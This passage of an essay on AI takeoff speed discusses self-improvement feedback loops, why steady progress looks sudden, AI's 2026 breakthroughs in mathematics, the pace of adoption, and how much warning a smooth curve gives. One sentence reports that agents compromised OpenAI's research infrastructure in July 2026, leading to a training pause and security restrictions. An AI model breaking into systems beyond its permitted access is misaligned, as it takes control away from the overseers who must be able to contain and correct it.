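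Judgment about which ideas to pursue is harder to automate, partly because it can take months to find out whether a decision was good. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to follow up. OpenAI classifies only a tiny share of agents' output as planning, but this is weak evidence for Lambert's view, because a one-page plan can determine a month's work and call for thousands of lines of code. Judgment also doesn't have to be perfect when experiments are cheap, since a company can test ten ideas instead of arguing about which is best, though it can't afford to do that with the largest training runs.

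AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that feed back into AI research from the "broad" ones that affect the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. Software efficiency could therefore explode while AI remained mediocre at many ordinary jobs, and firms would take further time to adopt it. Such an AI wouldn't be AGI by Ng's definition, but it would give researchers a much better chance of finding whatever was missing.

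Developers can also deliberately slow the loop. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it placed new security restrictions on its Astra models. Within a week, computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on those models had fallen by another 59 percent, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore mostly shift research to other models.

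### Beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they define as AI more capable than large organizations of people. Developers could keep scaling up the same kind of system, invent a new kind, combine many AIs into a collective, or let AI improve itself. These routes could all contribute at once, so self-improvement might matter even if it couldn't produce superintelligence alone.

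The estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute assumes that hardware improvements increase compute per dollar about 1.5-fold each year, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and software becomes about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, rounded down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion over a decade.

Investment can't keep up its part of that growth, 2.5-fold a year, for ten years. Annual spending would rise about 9,500-fold, so a company that began with $100 billion a year would end up spending several times the world's annual output. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without growing investment, the other two trends would cut the compute cost of a given AI task about fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

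How quickly capability would rise as a result is much less certain. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, even exponential growth in compute produces only steady gains. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially, and self-improvement could make it grow faster still. Genewein and colleagues expect any hyperbolic growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what level. Growth could flatten before AI research is fully automated, or only at a level so far beyond human ability that the limit would make little difference to people living through the rise.

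## Why can steady progress look sudden from outside?

People living through a steady rise in AI capability would see it only through products, announcements, and the occasional machine doing something that only people could do before. The rise can look like a leap to them when AI crosses a line that matters to people or passes quickly through the range of human skill. It can also look sudden because companies choose when to show their work and most people check on AI only occasionally. All of these factors shaped how mathematicians experienced the sixteen months in which AI went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis.

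### Steady engines, vanishing horses

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, gives two examples of the threshold effect in his 2025 essay *Horses*. In one, according to *step changes from steady progress*, a set of notes on the essay, engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years. This made little difference to horses for the first 120 years, and then 90 percent of them disappeared within a generation. At that pace, engines were nine times as good after 120 years, but they improved by less than 60 percent in the roughly 25 years it took them to replace horses.

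Jones's other example is chess. Programs gained about 50 points a year for 40 years on the Elo scale, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score. Against a grandmaster whose rating never changes, a program that improves at this pace would do as follows, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Time | Program's rating compared with the grandmaster's | Program's expected score in 100 games |
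|---|---|---|
| 20 years before equality | 1,000 points lower | 0.3 |
| 10 years before | 500 lower | 5 |
| 5 years before | 250 lower | 19 |
| Equality | The same | 50 |
| 5 years after | 250 higher | 81 |
| 10 years after | 500 higher | 95 |

The program's score rises by 5 percentage points in the first decade of the table and by 45 in the second, though its rating rises by the same amount in both. A grandmaster who has watched programs improve for thirty years and still scores 95 percent against them may feel safe for another thirty, but at this rate the programs will draw level in ten. According to the notes, grandmasters went from winning nine games in ten to losing nine in ten within a decade. By the Elo formula, that takes about 15 years at 50 points a year, so a decade is a bit too short, but steady improvement does produce this kind of rapid reversal.

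An AI agent can also become worth using well before it matches a person. Suppose a programmer can do a task in an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the programmer does the task anyway. With a success rate of 45 percent, using the agent takes 63 minutes on average, so it isn't worth using. At 55 percent, it takes 57 minutes. The agent has improved only slightly, but it now saves time, and thousands of programmers may discover this in the same month.

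How abrupt this looks depends on how close together the thresholds are. If checking takes 10 minutes in one job and 50 in another, the agent starts saving time at success rates of 17 and 83 percent, and years could pass between the two. Horses did mostly one kind of work, pulling, so engines overtook them at nearly all of it at about the same time. People do many kinds of work, so AI should overtake them less abruptly, unless one general system improves at all of them together.

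### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has argued that people overestimate the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein. The two are close together on a scale that includes mice and superintelligence, so an AI that took decades to reach the dull person's level could pass Einstein's soon afterward.

The history of board games only partly supports this. A draughts program beat a strong amateur in 1962, and another program won the world title 32 years later. In chess, 30 years passed between a program's first tournament win against a person in 1967 and Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go programs could beat absolute beginners by the late 1960s but didn't beat one of the world's best players until 2016.

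The range of skill among experts is much narrower. A program first beat a chess grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, only nine years before Kasparov lost. AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, five months later. A chess program that gained 50 Elo points a year would need about 34 years to go from a club player's 1200 to 2882, the highest rating any person has reached, but less than eight years from a grandmaster's 2500.

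How narrow the range of human ability looks depends on when someone starts watching. A person who follows a field from its first clumsy programs sees a long climb. Most newspapers start covering it around the time a machine first beats a professional, and anyone who starts watching then sees only a short climb.

More compute and better training can shorten the time a program takes to go from beginner to champion level. AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, started with random moves and within three days surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind's staff could watch its rating climb hour by hour, but everyone else learned about its progress when DeepMind published a paper.

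### What companies show, and when

Secrecy doesn't make the underlying progress less gradual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts that research teams would add new abilities in small steps even in the extreme case where governments ran AI development like the Manhattan Project and kept the advances secret.

Release schedules alone can make steady progress look like a series of jumps. If AI gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index and a company releases a model every six months, each model scores 7 points higher than the last. Someone who tries AI only every two years sees a 28-point jump, more than twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

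Holding back finished models can also make steady progress look sudden if the length of the delay changes. When a company always waits six months, the public sees each model six months late, but the steps between models are the usual size. If the company starts releasing models after one month instead, the first of them includes five extra months of progress, and the step is about 13 points instead of 7. Outsiders would probably conclude that research had sped up.

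Companies also publish results in batches. In October 2026, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, an event that mathematicians now call "The Drop" (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). OpenAI had announced ten results from its new Astra model on August 1. If it had found the 706 at an even pace after that and published each one immediately, mathematicians would have received about 11 a day. That would also have been alarming, but it would not have stood out as a single event.

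### Looking rarely, and in straight lines

Most people form an impression of AI and revise it only when something forces them to. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives an example from image generation. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, a type of neural network, produced poor black-and-white pictures of human faces. By late 2018, they produced nearly photorealistic ones. In between, each paper improved slightly on the last and used more compute, and no project leaped ahead.

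A researcher who read those papers as they came out saw a run of modest advances, but to someone who saw one of the 2014 pictures and then nothing until 2018, computers seemed to have suddenly learned to fake photographs. The post treats this as continuous progress and predicts that generated video would improve in the same way, from simple low-resolution clips to high definition. The sudden appearance of high-definition generated video in late 2019 would have been evidence against the view.

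In the 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly describes progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical to people facing forward and flat to people looking back. Exponential growth looks this way from every point on the curve. If a quantity doubles every year and now stands at 100, it gained about 97 over the past five years and will gain 3,100 over the next five. By then, that gain of 3,100 will look small compared with the 99,200 to be added in the following five years.

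Altman expects the change to feel manageable because people will get used to each advance before the next one arrives. This is more plausible for someone who works at OpenAI and sees every step. Someone who sees only every fourth step has less chance to get used to the changes.

Straight-line extrapolation makes the surprise bigger. If the length of task that an AI can complete goes from one hour to two in four months, someone who expects another hour every four months will forecast seven hours at the end of two years. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 64 hours. A change of slope has the same effect. Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year between 2022 and 2024, so someone extrapolating from those years would have expected it to rise 12 more points by 2026, but it rose 28.

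Steady progress can surprise even people who are paying attention. A journalist with 25 years' experience wrote in Quanta Magazine (2026) that they began reporting on AI in mathematics in late 2025, expecting to find a few niche uses. Some months later, they had concluded that fundamental change was coming, and they admitted misjudging what exponential growth can do.

### Did anyone see it coming?

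AI progress can surprise people because they lack information that others have, or because nobody could have predicted it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list "unpredictability" among the factors that make every AI risk worse, because capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. But experts can also be wrong about something predictable. AI progress in mathematics is a good case for telling the two kinds of surprise apart, because many people made numerical forecasts about it.

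*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from more than 330 specialists in AI, economics and policy. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median expert gave a 20.4 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. The panel's 60 superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, gave 20.5 percent for 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, so specialist knowledge made almost no difference to that forecast. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) shows a community median of December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters.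 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems in September 2026.

These forecasts are less wrong than they look, because they depended on strict rules for what counts as a solution. The Clay Institute recognizes a solution only after publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the one problem solved before 2026, this process took seven years. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave 2027 only a 2 percent chance for this reason. Metaculus requires that the AI worked independently and that the solution was published in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof from September 2026 could still meet the Clay rules before 2030, but the delay must have lowered some estimates.

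The mathematician Daniel Litt didn't have this excuse. In March 2025, he offered three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Those odds make sense only for someone who thinks the chance of such an AI is below 25 percent. Litt conceded in August 2026, before any AI paper had met the standard, because he expected one very soon.

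In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt explains why he lost his bet. In 2025, models already knew so much mathematics that a human with the same knowledge would have been doing excellent research. The models weren't, so Litt inferred that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of these turned out to be much easier to add than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models were so far beyond people in other respects.

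Some of the information forecasters needed was public. Mayland recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press coverage suggested it was the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. A different company solved that problem about 20 months later. Mayland took Hassabis seriously enough to put 40 percent on 2030, twice the panel's median. Other forecasters missed the remark or discounted it. There was some reason to discount it, since heads of AI companies make many predictions and not all of them come true.

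The later misses are harder to explain away. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao, who follows AI closely, guessed that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), he said this only a month before the proof came out, and the proof took about six weeks. If both figures are right, work on the proof had already begun when he made his guess.

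Events with a 10 percent chance do happen one time in ten, and these misses aren't independent, since a single fast year accounts for all of them. But the forecasts that missed were all too late. If the error were purely due to unpredictability, some forecasts would have been too early as well, though people hear less about those. Most of the error probably came from not knowing what the companies already had, and from assuming the flat part of the curve would continue. Probably no one could have predicted which problem would be solved, or in which month. Even Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who produced the Riemann proof with Claude, wrote that he was amazed by what he saw along the way (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

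### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that no model solved the sixth and last problem. A year later, two Chinese systems got full marks, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Anyone who judged AI by the olympiad would have seen it gain one problem in that year.

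A more careful observer in July 2025 might have extrapolated from time horizons. Contestants get an hour and a half per problem on average. If the horizon doubled every four months, AI would have been ready for 24-hour problems by November 2026, but still far from ready for a question that had been open for 167 years. But that trend comes mostly from software tasks and describes how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt. In mathematics, a company can pay for thousands of attempts and needs only one to work.

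Research results came next. Nature (2026) reported that Liam Price, an amateur with no formal training, used ChatGPT to solve one of the more than 1,000 problems that Paul Erdős collected, with a strategy that surprised specialists. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart, as The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) explains. Williams calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. After that, outsiders had good reason to expect more such results, but little basis for predicting how many or how soon.

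In July, soon after ChatGPT had solved two other major problems, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. Howlett writes in *The summer AI ate math* (2026) that a few months earlier, any one of these results would have earned a young mathematician a prestigious publication and a tenure-track job. Days after the disproof, Tao told the field's largest congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices." OpenAI's ten results followed on August 1, and Litt conceded within days. By then, a specialist who looked at the evidence could see the direction of progress, though not its pace.

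On September 8, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. Some of the suddenness therefore came from money, because a company that can afford to run 10,000 agents at once can do a century of work in four days if the work divides well. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence of what the agents could do alone.

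Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 papers in the Drop of early October and knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One gives a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The usual method takes about n log n steps, and the new one lowers the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. No engineer will notice the difference, but mathematicians care a great deal whether the exponent can be below 1 at all, so even a tiny improvement can be historic in their field.

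On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how often prime numbers occur. He had worked with Claude models that Anthropic had not released. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the programming language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

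The schoolbook method for multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and columns takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.376 between 1969 and 1990, but had only reached 2.371 by 2024. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that on November 24 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent for very large tables is 2.25. By AI Impacts' measure, this put progress about a thousand years ahead of the pace since 1990, or about nine years ahead of the average pace since 1969. But this was a jump in what people know about multiplication, and AI's own ability need not have jumped nearly as much.

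### What 268 young mathematicians felt

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9 percent said it had risen. Motivation had dropped for 77 percent and grown for 10 percent. Eighty-six respondents said they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on, and 6 said they would be very happy.

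Almost all respondents answered before The Drop, so the survey mostly measures their reaction to Navier–Stokes and the summer's results. At its usual pace, AI would have gained about three points on Epoch's index over those months, less than half the gain between releases six months apart. That was enough to make most respondents doubt their careers.

Much of the apparent suddenness comes from how slowly mathematicians' work and careers move. A young mathematician spends years on a PhD, several more as a postdoc, and months on a single problem, so a change that takes ten weeks seems sudden even if AI improves steadily. DeepTech retells a story from the survey about a research group that shared one of these months-long problems with a visitor and agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents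 said they no longer dared to list ideas for future research at the end of their papers.

The survey is limited because it began as an informal questionnaire in one department, and people who were upset had more reason to fill it in. It also measures morale, which depends on jobs and funding as well as on AI. About three-quarters of respondents expect AI to make tenure harder to get, and one pointed out that a postdoc costs a university $40,000 a year, while AI for a professor might cost $2,000. Still, respondents' spending suggests that their answers are sincere. Over half of those who use AI for research dislike it, but more than 60 percent pay for it themselves, and about 17 percent of all respondents spend $200 a month on it.

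### A jump in ability or a line crossed?

Steady progress can look sudden when it crosses a threshold that people notice, as AI has in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, date AI's ability to do mathematical research to 2026, and write that a model can now produce a decent result within an hour. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember that proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, quote Buckmaster's description of Navier–Stokes as "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." The comparison fits because Deep Blue's victory was a sudden event, but chess computers' ratings had been rising steadily for years.

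The line between failure and success is unusually sharp for open problems, because mathematicians have already solved the ones they could. An AI slightly weaker than the best mathematicians solves none of the rest, except those nobody has tried very hard to solve, however fast it is improving. Once it matches them, it reaches a backlog that has built up over decades. For example, if the difficulties of 1,000 open problems followed a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, an AI whose ability rose from 3 to 7 in steps of 1 would have solved 1, 23, 159, 500 and then 841 of them. The step from 4 to 5 alone would add 136 solutions, about six times as many as the AI had found before.

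AI probably also improved somewhat faster than usual in 2026, but there is little evidence of a jump of many years. From May onward, notable results arrived every month or two, and outsiders could follow most of them. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so neither seems to have had a method that put it far ahead. The November record on Epoch's index was at most about five months ahead of trend.

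The Riemann hypothesis may also have been closer to a solution than mathematicians thought. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Italian mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo released a 900-page draft proof that he had shared with colleagues months earlier. He had worked on it alone for almost 12 years. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, but if it holds up, one person without AI reached the same result at about the same time, and Tao, who had guessed 2050, was wrong about how close the problem was to a solution as well as about AI.

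Nobody knows how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams takes this seriously but also considers that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Litt's experience is a reason for some caution. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but found that the high-quality work was a small part of what mathematicians do.

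The main gap in the case against a jump is that no outsider has run the tests in Epoch's index on the internal models behind the Riemann proof. If a public version scores within a few points of the trend, November's events seemed dramatic mostly because of the threshold, the backlog and the number of agents. If it scores 20 or 30 points above the trend, Anthropic's staff had seen a jump that did not appear in the public record.

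## How fast would gains reach society, and how much warning would there be?

Mathematicians felt AI's progress within weeks because a proof takes effect as soon as someone publishes it. Most work takes more steps to change. Before AI changes how a hospital runs, someone has to build a product, the hospital has to buy it, the staff have to use it, and managers have to rewrite procedures that were designed without it. Economists call this spread of a capability into products, workplaces and institutions diffusion. If diffusion is slow, even a sudden advance in the laboratory could reach most people gradually.

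### From a new method to reorganized work

The best-known case for slow diffusion comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In April 2025 they published the essay that gave their position its name, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" doesn't mean minor here, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They mean that AI will change the world over decades, through the same stages as earlier inventions. One of Narayanan's slides gives an example and a measure for each stage:

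| Stage | What happens | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find a new method | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Developers turn it into a product | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps people |
| Early adoption | People start to use it | Individuals create simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | People and organizations change how they work | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators |

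The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

Later stages also hold back earlier ones, because developers learn from use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, an AI system that became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to try each improvement on real roads. Similarly, the software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed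 two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added evidence that unreliability is part of the delay. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might do the same 70 percent of tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any task. A business can automate work only with the first kind of agent, but the benchmarks Narayanan's team examined don't distinguish the two. The team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, whether agents can detect their own failures, and whether people can undo the damage. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

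When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the overall gain. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of software engineers' work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast.

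Narayanan therefore argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if a company builds an AI that designs its own successor. Such a system might improve speed and efficiency, which a computer can check, without becoming much more creative. It would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan agrees that AGI has arrived in one sense, much weaker than Ng's, because existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement.

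This position is compatible with fast progress in the laboratory. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also want to remove some of the obstacles. For example, if AI produces more drug candidates than anyone can test, they would ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing.

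The claim that nothing will put everyone out of work overnight is much easier to defend than the claim that the transition will take decades. If AI replaced a tenth of office workers within two years, Narayanan would be right about the first claim, but the change would still be sudden for those workers.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Even if the first useful AI system spreads slowly, the most important one could spread quickly. A company may take two years to connect its first language model to its files, train staff and satisfy its lawyers, but it doesn't have to repeat all of this for the next model. It can often switch to a better model by changing a setting, whereas factories had to install wires and motors to use electricity.

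AI can also do some of the work of adoption. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to reorganize jobs around earlier technologies. For example, people had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, but an AI agent can read a company's manuals and write the software that connects it to an old database. An agent can't change the law or be held responsible when a patient dies, so this argument is stronger for an advertising agency than for a hospital.

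Existing firms also don't all have to adapt, because new ones can organize themselves around AI from the start and take their customers. *Lab vs. Life* compares these new firms to Uber, which grew by disregarding taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety concerns, liability and regulation will still limit the pace of adoption, and that they should. But safety concerns don't always slow adoption. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

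Some effects hardly depend on widespread adoption of AI. A few skilled hackers with a strong model can attack thousands of companies that have never bought an AI product. A single research group can publish a discovery that changes its field. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Its system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day.

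### Clark's speech to the economists

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case for rapid change to central bankers and finance officials in Bangkok on October 17, 2026. In the speech, which he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said that the singularity had begun, by which he meant a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His main argument was about the supply of researchers. Training a scientist takes 10 or 15 years, but a company can copy a trained AI as often as its computers allow. The world has about 10 million scientists, and Clark asked what would happen when they could direct a billion virtual ones.

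In one of Anthropic's economic scenarios, US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026), that is nearly 50 percent more than today and would require growth of about 10 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in a little over seven years, so even this scenario is slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

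The scenario assumes that AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and that it spreads quickly. Narayanan disputes the second assumption, so the $44 trillion figure isn't evidence against him. Most of Clark's evidence concerns the invention stage. For instance, he noted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had risen from 2 to 94 percent since late 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) points out that such scores measure performance on particular tests, not gains across the economy, and that an April IMF staff note ties AI's economic effects to how widely people adopt it.

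Clark and his critics disagree less than this suggests. He told the economists that a huge number of proposed drugs would be of little use if only a handful could be tested, and he urged governments to build laboratories and robots in advance. In an interview, The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, he and a colleague discuss why capabilities spread slowly through the economy, including the fact that much of a company's knowledge isn't written down. Clark and Narayanan mainly disagree about timing. Clark expects the way people work to change in large parts of the economy over "the next few years", while Narayanan expects that to take decades.

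### What the adoption data show

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 percent. Anyone unaware of the new wording would mistake that rise for a sudden jump in adoption.

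Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it follows an S-shaped curve at the same pace, it will pass 50 percent around the end of 2028 and 90 percent in 2033. Over those 46 weeks, the number of businesses using AI grew about 1.4-fold. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would have grown about sixfold over the same period. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, but adoption is growing more slowly than capability.

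AI adoption differs widely between firms. Using data released on October 22, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, showed that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. Adoption in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent and stayed above the national average, even though safety concerns might be expected to slow it there. The survey counts a clinic as a user whether AI reads its scans or drafts its newsletter, so some of this use could be administrative rather than medical.

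Use also tends to be shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Census Bureau likewise found that in the winter of 2023–24, 94.6 percent of businesses said AI hadn't changed how many people they employed, and 95.7 percent said so two years later.

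The executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. In Anthropic's scenario, US output would grow by a third in three years. Even if growth without AI were 3 percent a year, AI would have to add about 24 percentage points, 30 times as much as the executives expected.

So far, the data favor Narayanan and Kapoor. But both sets of answers about jobs date from early 2026, before most of the year's advances, and executives who have seen no effect may simply expect that to continue. The data also mostly cover the first useful systems, so they can't show how quickly a much better model would spread through firms that already use AI. A fairer test will come when agents become reliable enough to work without supervision. If hours of use then rise steeply within a year, adoption was slow because AI wasn't good enough, and if they don't, it is slow because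 organizations take time to change.

### Learning from one release at a time

In a 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

How developers should be cautious depends on whether progress is sudden or continuous. If a jump is coming, they should treat today's systems as more dangerous than they look, because they may get no practice with systems of intermediate ability. OpenAI took this approach in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months. If progress is continuous, the best way to prepare for the next system is to release the current one, see how people use and misuse it, and fix what goes wrong. The sepsis tool supports this argument,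 since only its use in real hospitals revealed how badly it worked.

Learning from releases works only if the mistakes are survivable and the lessons come in time. People who disagree about AI's dangers often disagree about these two conditions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare arguments from podcast interviews. The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about questions such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

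Releases also give the public no information about models that companies keep to themselves. A developer with a much stronger internal model learns from a different series of systems than everyone else.

### When a smooth curve gives no useful warning

Whether a warning is useful depends on how long it lasts and how long the response takes. The length of the warning is roughly

warning time = n × D + a − d

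Here n is the number of times capability doubles between the first clear sign and the dangerous level, and D is the time each doubling takes. The time the effect needs to spread is a, and d is the delay before outsiders learn of the sign. For mass unemployment, a could be many years, which would give governments extra time. For a cyberattack or a new weapon, a may be close to zero.

The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months from proposal to entry into force. ChatGPT came out halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. Technical reviews are quicker, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than the roughly nine weeks GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch's index.

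Suppose an AI agent becomes able to cause serious harm when it can complete tasks that take a person 64 hours, and the first clear sign comes when it can complete 8-hour tasks. That leaves three doublings. If a and d are both zero, the warning times are:

| Doubling time | Warning | Time left after an 11-week review | Longest task AI can do when legislators must start on a 40-month law |
|---|---|---|---|
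| 12 months | 36 months | 33.5 months | About 6 hours |
| 7 months | 21 months | 18.5 months | About 73 minutes |
| 4 months | 12 months | 9.5 months | Under 4 minutes |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3.5 months | A fraction of a second |

Progress is continuous in every row, but the 40-month law arrives too late in all of them if legislators wait until AI can do 8-hour tasks. At a doubling time of four months, they would have to start work on it when AI could do only four-minute tasks, and few would take the danger seriously. If the developer also keeps the 8-hour model secret for six months, outsiders lose half of a 12-month warning and all of a 6-month one.

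Some people can still get enough warning from the same curve to act in time. A company can withdraw a model within hours, and a regulator that already has the power to stop a release doesn't need a new law. OpenAI's argument therefore applies much better to developers, who see every step and can act at once, than to legislatures.

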